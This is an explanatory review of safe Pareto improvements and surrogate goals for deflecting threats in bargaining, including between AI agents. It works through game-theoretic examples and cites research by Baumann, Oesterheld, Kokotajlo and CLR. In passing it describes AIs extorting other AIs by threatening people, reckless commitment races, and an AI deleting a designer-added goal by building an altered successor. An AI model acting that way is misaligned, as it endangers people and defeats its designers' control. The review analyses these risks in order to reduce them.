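# Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements: reducing the cost of failed bargaining

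## Why bargaining fails and what commitments can change

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to the way two or more parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with an invented dispute. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want to annex an empty desert that has oil under it. If both send armies, they will fight a devastating war. Each parliament has handed the decision to a commission of able strategists, and neither parliament can predict what the commissions will do. But the parliaments can change the instructions. Each tells its commission to send only the country's leader instead of an army, to either claim the desert or yield it, and to treat a standoff between the two leaders as if it were as bad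 as war. Each instruction holds only if the other country gives the same one. To the commissions, the choice and the stakes are the same as before, so they should press or yield just as they would have with armies. If one would have yielded, the other country still gets the desert. If both would have pressed, the two leaders end up in a standoff instead of the countries going to war.

The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, describes another version in which the two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A closely related idea is the surrogate goal, something extra and harmless that an agent comes to protect so that threats target it instead of what the agent already valued. Both approaches make failed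 bargaining less harmful without trying to change who gets what. This is a slightly odd aim, since the natural response to a looming war is to look for a deal that avoids it. The case for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) therefore depends on why capable parties sometimes cannot find such a deal.

### Chicken and its three equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It describes a dispute by listing each player's options and how much each player values every combination of choices. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must either Dare (drive on) or Swerve. The payoffs come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). In each cell, the first number is the payoff for the driver who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff for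 the driver who chooses the column.

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves no player worse off, and a strict one if it also leaves at least one player better off. Every other outcome in the table is a strict Pareto improvement on the crash. Moving from (5, 1) to (3, 3) is not a Pareto improvement, because the daring driver's payoff falls from 5 to 3.

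An action strictly dominates another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Neither action in Chicken dominates the other, because Daring is better than Swerving against a driver who Swerves (5 rather than 3) but much worse against one who Dares. The standard example of dominance is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player then gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

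Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. Chicken has two easy ones, in which one driver Dares and the other Swerves. It has a third in which both choose at random. If the other driver Dares with probability p, then

- Daring pays −9p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 14p on average;
- Swerving pays 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p.

The two are equal when p = 1/6. If each driver Dares one time in six, neither can gain by doing otherwise. They crash in one game out of 36 on average, and each driver's average payoff is 8/3, or about 2.67, slightly less than the 3 each would get if both always Swerved.

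### Why able players still crash

The drivers cannot tell from the table which equilibrium they are in. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. If each driver expects the other to Swerve and makes the best reply, which is not to Swerve, they crash. Skilled players face the same problem because they have no universally accepted procedure to rely on for choosing among equilibria.

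The drivers could sign a contract to toss a coin over who Dares and who Swerves. The coin toss is worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3 to each of them, which is more than they get from the random equilibrium. But a driver who believes that the other will Dare with a probability p below 1/7 expects more than 3 from Daring (because 5 − 14p > 3), and so won't sign. Both drivers can believe this at the same time, even though they can't both be right, and then neither will sign.

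Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that even drivers without such confidence may have no idea how the game would go by default, so they can't tell whether the coin improves on it. Asking each other for an honest forecast doesn't help much, because a driver who privately expects to Swerve still gains by announcing the opposite, since the other driver will Swerve if they believe it.

Political science has its own version of this puzzle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight when fighting costs both of them something. Imagine that two states may divide $100 in any way they can agree on, or else pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum with even chances. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and any split that gives both more than $30 beats it. In general, count the prize as 1, let state A win with probability p, and let war cost the two states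 c_A and c_B. If neither minds risk for its own sake, both prefer peace at any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B. The costs of war create the room for a deal. Even a prize that nobody can divide need not close that room, since the parties can draw lots for it. (Mafia families, Fearon notes, have apparently allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid fighting over them.)

Now suppose each state is certain it would win. Each then values war at $80, so together they want $160 out of $100, and no split will satisfy both. Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew far more about its own recently reformed army. It could not simply announce what it knew, because Russia would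 have had no reason to believe it.

Fearon argues that the main rational causes of war are private information that states have reason to misrepresent and the inability to make binding promises. The game of Chicken suggests another cause, uncertainty about who will give way. Both drivers know all the payoffs, but they can still crash because they move at the same time and neither knows whether the other will swerve. In Fearon's simple model, war doesn't happen without private information because one state moves first and the other responds, so both know who has to give way.

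### Threats and clashing demands

In the desert and road examples, each side claims a share for itself, the claims add up to more than there is, and the damage comes from neither backing down. In a threat, by contrast, one party, the threatener, announces that it will harm another, the target, unless the target concedes. Carrying out the threat typically leaves the threatener worse off too. Daniel Kokotajlo, in his 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem*, recalls a friend who as a toddler would tell her parents that she was going to hold her breath until they gave her candy. She had no wish to stop breathing and threatened to do it only for leverage.

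The distinction matters because the remedies differ. One can try to change what a threatener targets, while the remedy for incompatible demands is to change what happens after they clash. Real disputes often involve both problems, as when a party demands 80% of something and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused.

The toddler was fairly harmless because she could not bind herself to go through with it.

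### Commitment cuts both ways

To commit is to give up the freedom to act differently later, and a commitment is credible if others can see that this freedom is gone. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins at Chicken, because the other driver can then choose only between payoffs of 1 and −9. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described bargaining as a struggle to convince the other side that one is committed, and economists have modeled that struggle since the 1980s.

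In one of the latest papers, *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025), two players divide a prize. Each either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to a demand of at least half, and if their commitments are incompatible, both get nothing. When they play once, the only demand either player commits to is the entire prize. Either one player takes everything while the other stays flexible, or both risk demanding everything and sometimes end up with nothing. If the game is repeated and each division sets the precedent for the next round, there are equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs demand exactly half in almost every round. This is more encouraging for business partners who bargain every year than for parties to a one-time dispute. The repeated game also has wasteful equilibria, so the players again have to coordinate on a good one.

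The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about a version of this problem for AI systems. Suppose two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. If both do so, their demands total 120%. They could try to avoid this by adding an escape clause that drops the demand if the other side turns out to have locked in something incompatible. But an AI known to back down in that case invites high demands, so each may reason its way back to a commitment with no escape clause.

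Kokotajlo calls the general pattern a commitment race. Whoever commits first shapes what the others do, so everyone wants to commit early, and two parties who commit in ignorance of each other can lock in a disaster. He argues that even agents clever enough to foresee this could be caught in it, because an agent that waits to learn more risks finding that the other has already committed. It therefore commits while it still knows rather little. In reply to the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, he says that an AI could bind itself simply by altering its code, which no person can do, and that it might be less restrained by concern for its reputation. He gives no measurements to support these arguments. He described his claims as strong but weakly held and was not certain that the problem was a big one, although a year later he ranked it among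 the most important things to think about.

### Programs that read each other

The ability to commit also makes cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs and then chooses an action for its player. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can cooperate in equilibrium by both submitting a very short program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

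If both players submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else will face a defector and get at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

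A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one copy gains a comment, the original will defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies sturdier programs that run the opponent's program and respond to what it does, so they treat two programs that behave alike the same way. All of this was theory until recently, but language models can now write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they produced code that parses the opponent's program and adapts to it.

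Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach through some choice of strategies, as long as each player gets at least their threat point. A player's threat point is the most they can secure when everyone else acts to hold their payoff down. The construction extends the copy check so that matching programs play the chosen strategies and punish any player whose text differs.

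In Chicken, the worst one driver can do to the other is Dare. The other driver can still get 1 by Swerving, so each threat point is 1. Programs can then sustain (5, 1), (3, 3), (1, 5), and every other division of six points that gives each driver at least one. The drivers therefore have infinitely many ways to avoid the crash, but they still have to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld regard this as the limit of such theorems in general, because commitment makes every efficient outcome achievable, but agreeing on a particular one may require agreement about what would have happened by default.

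### What a fair division asks the parties to share

A rule for picking the fair outcome would settle the argument, and Nash (1950) derived one in *The Bargaining Problem*. He represented each available bargain as a pair of gains (u₁, u₂), measured from what the two parties would get with no agreement, and allowed them to draw lots between bargains. He required the solution to meet four conditions. No other available bargain should be better for both parties. If the situation looks the same from both sides, the two should gain equally. If they would choose a bargain from a set, they should also choose it from any subset that contains it. Rescaling either party's utility should make no difference, because its units are arbitrary. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the bargain that maximizes the product u₁ × u₂.

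Each condition sounds reasonable, but so do others that lead to a different solution. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also singles out exactly one solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose two farmers are dividing 100 units of water. Each values every unit they can use equally, and the second can use at most 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the first farmer 66.7 and the second 33.3, which is two-thirds of 100 and two-thirds of 50. If each farmer insists on the rule that gives them more, their demands total 116.7 units.

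Kokotajlo imagines the same clash between two AIs that have both resolved to punish bullies. One counts any demand above Nash's solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above Kalai and Smorodinsky's, so they are locked into war when they meet. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same two rules to show that an outcome that seems fair to one agent can seem exploitative to another, even when both know everyone's payoffs. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) treats such disagreements over principle as a main obstacle in bargaining problems where the available deals favour different parties.

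Agreeing on Nash's rule would still not be enough, because the parties would also have to agree on the no-agreement point from which the rule measures gains. If the drivers in Chicken would otherwise have played the random equilibrium, the rule gives them 3 each. If the first driver would have Dared and the second Swerved, it gives (5, 1), since no other outcome leaves both at least as well off. Nash also assumed that the parties have equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and he treated only the simpler case in which neither can affect the other without consent, which excludes wars and threats.

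An SPI requires the parties to agree on less than this. Aliceland and Bobbesia can disagree about who deserves the desert and about what their commissions would have done with armies, but they must agree that the commissions would handle the contest between leaders in the same way as one between armies.

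## How a surrogate goal moves a threat to a harmless target

In the desert dispute, the new instructions worked only if both countries gave them. But a party that expects threats can act alone by giving the threatener something harmless to aim at.

### Two versions of the idea

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's web page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the first account and coined the name in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). The broader idea that people might do better by changing their own preferences is older. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation traces it to Raub, who applied "preference adaptation" to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1990.

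In Baumann's example, Alice wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She therefore makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice might still pay, because the sphere would horrify her. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive. Baumann concedes that people can hardly change their wants like this. He has AI systems in mind. For example, an AI might threaten to kill people in order to extort another AI that controls money and has learned what people value.

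Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) independently considered a similar device in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He calls the risk of an AI bringing about something worse than human extinction a hyperexistential risk. He imagines an AI whose goals include a complete description of human values, V. Its designers add a second term, W, so that it maximizes U = V + W. Under W, the worst possible outcome is that a certain meaningless string of characters appears on a piece of paper. Anyone who wanted to extort the AI would then threaten to write the string.

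Yudkowsky also worried about accidents, such as a cosmic ray flipping the sign of U, which would make the AI pursue whatever it had most wanted to avoid. Without W, that would be the worst possible outcome by human values. Adding W would make the AI fill the universe with pieces of paper instead, which he considers no worse than ordinary extinction. This protection works only if the AI ranks the harmless event below every real harm. Deflecting a threat, however, only requires the agent to mind the harmless event about as much as the harm the threatener would otherwise have chosen.

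Yudkowsky describes this device but rejects it because he thinks the AI would delete W. The AI would realize that the string is likely to appear only because the AI minds it, and that building a successor that doesn't mind would make the string less likely. Ordinary values don't have this problem, since a successor that holds them will work to fulfil them. He considers replacing the string with an event that would sometimes happen anyway, which would give the AI some reason to keep caring about it, but the designers would then have to stop the AI from putting all its effort into preventing the event. He prefers to build early AI systems without a full description of human values, so that they contain no information about which outcomes are worse than death.

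Baumann replies that the agent could also come to care about keeping its new values. He admits he doesn't know how to build this in, because a flat ban on changing values would also block changes the agent has good reasons to make. He is more confident about agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the best overall policy for responding to whatever might happen and then sticking to it. If the best policy is to take threats about platinum spheres seriously, such an agent will do so without coming to hate platinum spheres, so it has no new value to delete.

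A related worry is that the agent might keep adopting surrogate goals. Once it hates the sphere, it could adopt a second surrogate goal to protect itself from threats involving spheres, then a third to protect the second. The Effective Altruism Foundation points out that each new goal must be a more tempting target than the last, so a long series could be much worse for the agent than a single surrogate goal.

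### What happens when the agent refuses

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more commercial example. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for his business. Alice, a rival, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. This is the default threat, the one she would make if Bob had done nothing to prepare.

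To prepare, Bob picks an event that wouldn't harm him but would cost Alice as much as the advertisements, such as Alice burning $100 of her own money. He makes his agent care exactly as much about preventing the burning as about preventing the advertisements, and he lets Alice verify this. Alice can now make a surrogate threat to burn the $100 unless Bob leaves the market. The agent is as likely to give in to this threat as to the original one. If it refuses, Alice burns her money and Bob's business is unharmed.

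Alice's threat to burn her own money can work if Bob's agent minds, even if Bob doesn't, because the agent makes the decision.

Suppose the two sides are contesting an asset worth 300 to each. The threatener loses 100 if it carries out the threat, and the default threat would harm the target by 1,000. The target yields with probability 0.6. It might refuse because it suspects a bluff or wants to discourage later threats. If the target refuses, the threatener always carries out the threat.

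| | Default threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Target yields (0.6)** | target −300, threatener +300 | target −300, threatener +300 |
| **Target refuses (0.4)** | target −1,000, threatener −100 | target 0, threatener −100 |
| **Average** | target −580, threatener +140 | target −180, threatener +140 |

The target's average loss falls from 580 to 180, and the threatener's average gain stays at 140. The agent counts the burning as a loss of 1,000, so it doesn't see the improvement and goes on deciding as before.

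The surrogate goal also reduces the target's expected loss at probabilities of yielding other than 0.6. If the target yields with probability p, its expected loss falls from 300p + 1,000(1 − p) to 300p, while the threatener's expected gain stays at 300p − 100(1 − p). The target saves 1,000(1 − p), so a surrogate goal helps most when the target seldom yields. The target still loses 300 when it yields, and Baumann warns that an extortionist can still gain power from what it collects.

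Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in surrogate goals: nobody has to estimate how the bargaining would otherwise have gone. The target could instead offer the threatener a fixed sum to leave it alone. In the example, the threatener would reject anything below 140, but the target could calculate that figure only if it knew how likely the threatener thought the target was to yield.

### What a surrogate goal has to be like

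The threatener's gain stays the same in the example only because carrying out the surrogate threat is as bad for the threatener as carrying out the default threat. Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-neutral if it makes threats neither more nor less attractive, and argues that surrogate goals should be as close to threatener-neutral as possible.

Suppose the threatener lost only 20 by carrying out the surrogate threat. The threatener would then gain 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 20 = 172 on average, and more targets would be worth threatening. A default threat is worth making only if the target's probability of yielding, p, is above 0.25, since 300p must exceed 100(1 − p). The surrogate threat would be worth making whenever p is above 1/16. Baumann calls this threatener-friendly. It would encourage extortion, which usually destroys more than it transfers.

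An alternative to a surrogate goal is to make threats less attractive, for instance by binding the agent to refuse them. But this threatener-hostile approach gives threateners a reason to punish whoever adopts it, to deter others from doing the same. They would aim the punishment at what the target originally cared about, because only that could influence the target while it was still deciding whether to change. Baumann doesn't think this argument is decisive, and says that some threatener-hostile measures may prove valuable.

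Neutrality is hard to maintain as circumstances change. Better mining could make platinum spheres cheap, while demand from other industries could make them almost impossible to produce. Death threats are also illegal, whereas threats to make spheres presumably aren't. Baumann suggests a rule that assigns a suitable surrogate goal to each set of circumstances. Burning money comes fairly close to such a rule, because the threatener can burn whatever sum the default threat would have cost.

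Baumann also wants the surrogate goal to be independent of the original ones. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would threaten both goals. Even if her surrogate goal is to prevent the sphere, Bob might threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere, to put more pressure on her. He therefore prefers a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that Alice minds a large sphere more than a small one. Bob can then increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere, and has less reason to threaten her life.

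The threatener must also believe the surrogate goal is real. If Bob thinks it is a trick, he will still threaten Alice's life, and she will respond as she would have without the surrogate goal. But once Alice hates the sphere, she has a reason to keep quiet about it, because telling people invites threats. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it.

Surrogate goals are harder to use when many agents adopt them. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to make the platinum sphere now pressures only Alice, while a threat to kill her still pressures the whole family, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. If people with different interests all choose the same surrogate goal, each becomes exposed to threats meant for the others. Ideally, surrogate goals would overlap exactly as much as the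 original goals do. Baumann doesn't know how separate agents would agree on such a scheme, or what would stop one of them from choosing a rarer goal in the hope of facing fewer threats.

He also suggests a more ambitious version, in which the surrogate goal is to prevent something the agent originally wanted. A threatener who carried out a threat would then be helping the target. He thinks this version is particularly fragile, since an agent that always opposed a good outcome would be working against its own interests.

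### Giving the threatener a reason to switch

If the two threats require the same resources and work equally well, the threatener has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat and might keep making the default threat out of habit.

One remedy that Oesterheld and colleagues mention is to make the agent slightly less willing to yield to default threats. If it yields with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6, the threatener gains only 0.55 × 300 − 0.45 × 100 = 120 on average from a default threat, compared with 140 from a surrogate threat. But some threateners may overlook or fail to understand the surrogate goal. Against them, the target's average loss would rise from 580 to 615, because it would refuse more threats that do real harm when carried out.

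The other remedy is to make surrogate threats slightly less costly to carry out. The agent then has to meet a condition that the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda calls concession equivalence. For any demand, the target must be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener r times as much to carry out. The threatener is indifferent between the two threats when r, the cost ratio, is 1, and prefers the surrogate threat when r is slightly above 1.

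If the surrogate threat costs 95 in the example, r is about 1.05 and the threatener's average gain rises from 140 to 142. The threatener gets the same 300 if the target yields and saves 5 if the target refuses, so it never does worse by switching. Baumann writes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that an infinitesimal concession of this kind would be enough without private information. When each side knows things the other doesn't, the concession may have to be larger.

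The cost ratio may also have to be larger if the threatener doubts that the agent will treat the two threats alike. Suppose the threatener believes that the agent yields to default threats with probability 0.6 but to surrogate threats with probability 0.55. A surrogate threat that costs 95 is worth about 122 to the threatener, less than the 140 it expects from the default threat. The threatener would switch only if the surrogate threat's cost fell below about 56, which means a cost ratio of at least 1.8. Even a small doubt can raise the required ratio considerably, at least with these numbers.

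A cost ratio above 1 also makes surrogate goals only approximately a safe Pareto improvement. The threatener might demand slightly more, because failure is now slightly less bad for it. CLR expects this effect to be very small when the ratio is close to 1.

### A policy instead of a new value

Concession equivalence is a condition on how the target responds to threats, and the target can meet it without changing what it values. CLR treats a surrogate goal, meaning a real dislike of some harmless event, as only one way to do this. The Effective Altruism Foundation likewise suggests that the target could commit to acting as if it had a surrogate goal when someone threatens it. One could build an agent that recognizes a surrogate threat, works out which default threat it stands for, and responds as it would to that threat. Oesterheld and colleagues have tried this with language models.

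This largely answers the objection that an agent with a surrogate goal would waste effort protecting it. An agent that really hated the burning of money might do so. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine such an agent spending its owner's resources on a campaign against art installations in which people burn banknotes to protest against capitalism. An agent with the narrower policy has no reason to interfere, because the artists aren't trying to extract anything from its owner.

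Baumann offers two ways to avoid the waste even if the agent's values do change. One is to choose an event that hardly ever happens unless someone makes a threat, like the appearance of a platinum sphere of an exact size. Yudkowsky suggests the opposite, an event that happens now and then anyway. An agent loses nothing in ordinary life by caring about a rare event, but it also has no reason to keep the goal. Baumann's other solution is to make the surrogate goal dormant, so that the agent minds the sphere only if someone makes it as the result of a threat.

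Both the dormant goal and the narrow policy require the agent to tell a threat from an ordinary offer, which is difficult. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is profitable, points out that extortion and trade have the same payoff structure, because in both the parties negotiate over a payment that leaves each better off than if the deal fails. They differ in whether the refused party would do something harmful that it would not otherwise have done, and this depends on a rather vague idea of what it would have done by default.

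### Why not refuse every threat?

If the target could convince everyone that it would never yield, nobody would have a reason to threaten it. A threatener who believed this would expect to spend 100 and get nothing. The target would then lose nothing, which is better than losing 180 with a surrogate goal. Governments sometimes try this. The United States, for example, has a public policy of never giving in to ransom demands from terrorists.

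The target doesn't have to refuse every time. In the example, threats stop being worthwhile once the target yields less than a quarter of the time. In a discussion of CLR's agenda, one commenter predicted that smart agents would yield sometimes, but too rarely to make threats worthwhile, and so would have little trouble with them.

DiGiovanni, who wrote the agenda, replied that this policy deters only threateners who know about it in time. A threatener might commit itself while it still expects the target to yield, and the target's firmness then comes too late to deter it. Suppose a policy of total refusal deters 80 of 100 threateners who would otherwise all have made threats. The other 20 carry out their threats and do 1,000 units of harm each, so the target loses an average of 200 per threatener across all 100. With the surrogate goal, it would have lost an average of 180.

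Better prediction wouldn't necessarily help. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up. But according to the essay, it is just as plausible that the threatener visibly commits to carrying out the threat and that the target foresees this and yields. The essay finds no obvious solution even in this extreme case.

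Refusal also makes the threatener worse off, so it may provoke the kind of punishment Baumann describes. A surrogate goal leaves the threatener's prospects unchanged, so the threatener has no reason to resist it.

The target can also combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusing threats. An agent that refuses all threats alike still satisfies concession equivalence, and a threatener who has already committed to act would rather burn 95 than spend 100 on an attack. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before any tougher policy, so that if threateners punish the target for its toughness, they harm nothing it originally cared about.

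## Private information, uncertainty and credibility in redirecting threats

If the target knows exactly what each threat would cost the threatener to carry out, the surrogate threat needs to be only slightly cheaper than the default threat. Usually, though, the target has to guess. Alice, the rival who wants Bob out of the local market, may expect her advertisements to win over some of his customers, so that spending $100 on them has a net cost of about $60. Burning $95 would then cost her more than advertising. She may also want a reputation for carrying out her threats, and people who have never heard of surrogate goals wouldn't recognize burning money as carrying one out.

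Private information is the first obstacle in Baumann's 2018 list. The threatener chooses what to threaten, and its information may favor the original goal even when the target's information favors the surrogate. One remedy is to make the surrogate more attractive to threateners, either by making it easier to threaten or by making the target care more about it. But this also benefits threateners who would have switched to the surrogate anyway.

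In the earlier dispute over an asset worth 300, the target yields with probability 0.6. If the default threat privately costs the threatener 60 to carry out instead of 100, it is worth 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 60 = 156, which beats the 142 from a surrogate threat that costs 95. If the agent minded the surrogate harm more and yielded to it with probability 0.7, the surrogate threat would be worth about 182, and this threatener would switch to it. Threateners with ordinary costs would also make the surrogate threat, and would gain about 182 instead of 142. The target's average payment would rise from 180 to 210.

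### When only the threatener knows its costs

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this trade-off. The target first decides whether to give up something worth R. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out a threat that would harm the target by T, which is more than R. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener even slightly worse off, and only this encounter matters, the threatener will back down. The target can foresee this, so it refuses.

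To explain why some threats are still believable, Baumann gives the threatener a private payoff θ from carrying out the threat. This could be positive because of the effect on the threatener's reputation, for instance. The threatener carries out the threat only if θ is at least 0, and the target gives in if R < P(θ ≥ 0) × T. With R at 300 and T at 1,000, the target gives in if it thinks the chance that the threatener will follow through is above 30%. Otherwise it refuses, and sometimes the threat is carried out.

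With a surrogate goal there are two private payoffs, θ_O for carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ_S for carrying out one against the surrogate. Baumann assumes that the threatener fully believes in the surrogate goal and picks the threat with the higher payoff. If p is the probability that the threatener carries out its threat, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

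Against this he sets a loss of bargaining power. If the parties settle by Nash's rule, the target pays α(T − C)/2, where C is the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat and α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. Every unit taken off the threatener's cost therefore adds α/2 to the payment. The expected loss is

α × E[(θ_S − θ_O)⁺] / 2,

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero, because a threatener who finds the surrogate threat more expensive just makes the default threat.

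In Baumann's example, the two payoffs are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the surrogate's mean is higher by the average discount. The table applies his formulas to a threat that would do 1,000 units of harm, with p = 0.4, α = 1 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Average discount | Threateners who choose the surrogate | Harm avoided | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
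|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 200 | 6 | 194 |
| 20 | 76% | 304 | 12 | 292 |
| 40 | 92% | 369 | 21 | 348 |
| 60 | 98% | 393 | 30 | 363 |
| 80 | 99.8% | 399 | 40 | 359 |

The best discount here is about 60, whereas a tiny one would be enough if the target knew the threatener's costs. Baumann's general result is that no surrogate goal can attract nearly all threateners while keeping the bargaining loss negligible.

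The surrogate goal still pays off handsomely in the table, but mainly because the harm is so large. If the expected harm, p × T, were 10 instead of 400, a surrogate with no discount would save 5 and lose about 5.6. Baumann says that in some cases no degree of friendliness to threateners may be worthwhile. (With bell curves, a surrogate slightly more expensive than the default threat would still bring a tiny net gain, since the few threateners who chose it would be nearly indifferent.)

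The bargaining loss is probably too low, because the model holds the number of threats fixed, although a discount of 60 would make many new threats worth making. The model's two halves also fit together awkwardly, since the harm arises only when bargaining fails, while Nash's rule assumes the parties settle. Baumann calls his choice of no-agreement point debatable and is mostly interested in the shape of the trade-off, which probably holds despite these problems.

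### When the threatener is unsure about the target

A second paper from the same day, *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (2019), deals with a threatener who has to estimate how vulnerable each goal is. Vulnerability here covers how much the target cares, how costly the threat is to carry out and how third parties would react. Let X_i be the threatener's estimate for the initial goal and X_s its estimate for the surrogate goal. Both are random variables, and both sides know how uncertain they are. If U(x) is the threatener's utility from threatening a goal of vulnerability x, it threatens the surrogate only if

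E[U(X_s)] > E[U(X_i)].

If U is linear, only the averages matter, and a slightly higher average for the surrogate goal is enough to redirect the threat. But a threatener may lose a lot by threatening someone who turns out not to care, and gain little extra from someone who cares enormously. Such a threatener prefers to threaten the goal it knows more about. This will usually be the original goal, such as avoiding death, because people have no experience with surrogate goals like avoiding the creation of platinum spheres.

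One of Baumann's examples uses U(x) = 1 − 1/x and lognormal estimates, which suit a quantity that is the product of many independent factors. The threatener then chooses the surrogate only if

μ_s − σ_s²/2 > μ_i − σ_i²/2,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of vulnerability. Suppose the initial goal's vulnerability is exactly 2, which gives the threatener a utility of 0.5. The surrogate's median vulnerability is also 2, but σ_s is 1, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true figure differs from the median by a factor of more than 2.7. The surrogate's average vulnerability is then about 3.3, well above 2. Yet its expected utility to the threatener is only 0.18, because the chance of a nearly invulnerable target weighs so heavily. To win this threatener over, the target would have to raise the median above 3.3 and with it the average above 5.4.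 If σ_s were 0.5, a median of 2.3 and an average of 2.6 would do.

In the first model, a bigger discount always attracts a few more threateners. In this model, a threatener of a given type stays with the original goal until the surrogate crosses a threshold, so a concession too small to reach it doesn't change that threatener's choice. Baumann expects that the target can change μ_s more easily than σ_s, because σ_s reflects what the threatener doesn't know. The target may then have to give up a lot of bargaining power to make up for the threatener's ignorance.

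He leaves open whether real threateners have utility functions that create such a strong trade-off. Some might have the opposite preference. If U curves upwards and the threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the initial goal is, uncertainty makes the surrogate more attractive.

### Showing that the agent minds

Evidence about the agent would reduce σ_s directly, but the threatener has good reason to distrust evidence that comes from the target. As Baumann points out, a threatener acts on what it believes about the target's goals, so a target that successfully pretended to have a surrogate goal would do better than one that really had it. The pretender could refuse every surrogate threat and lose nothing.

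Threateners may suspect that a surrogate goal is fake. A better cost ratio can compensate for only a little doubt. In the dispute over the asset, a threatener who sees more than about a 22% chance that the goal is fake will prefer the default threat even when the surrogate threat costs nothing to carry out, so the target needs proof that the goal is real.

The second problem on Baumann's 2018 list arises because people usually judge what others care about by watching what they do. Someone who keeps avoiding danger gives good evidence of wanting to live, whereas an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal does nothing to protect it in ordinary life and so gives no such evidence. The agent could occasionally protect the surrogate to be seen doing so, but that wastes resources. A history of giving in to surrogate threats would be better evidence, though an agent could give in to small threats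 to build a reputation and then refuse a large one.

Readable code can reveal how an agent would respond to threats that nobody has made yet. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that anyone can inspect, could specify the goals of software delegates. But the delegates they have in mind are capable agents whose workings even their owners may not understand. A threatener who inspects the contract can verify the delegate's instructions, but not how well the delegate follows them. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that a language model might give in less readily to a threat it recognizes as a surrogate threat, because that threat would do the user no real harm. The threatener would then be right to doubt the surrogate goal, even though nobody had tried to deceive it.

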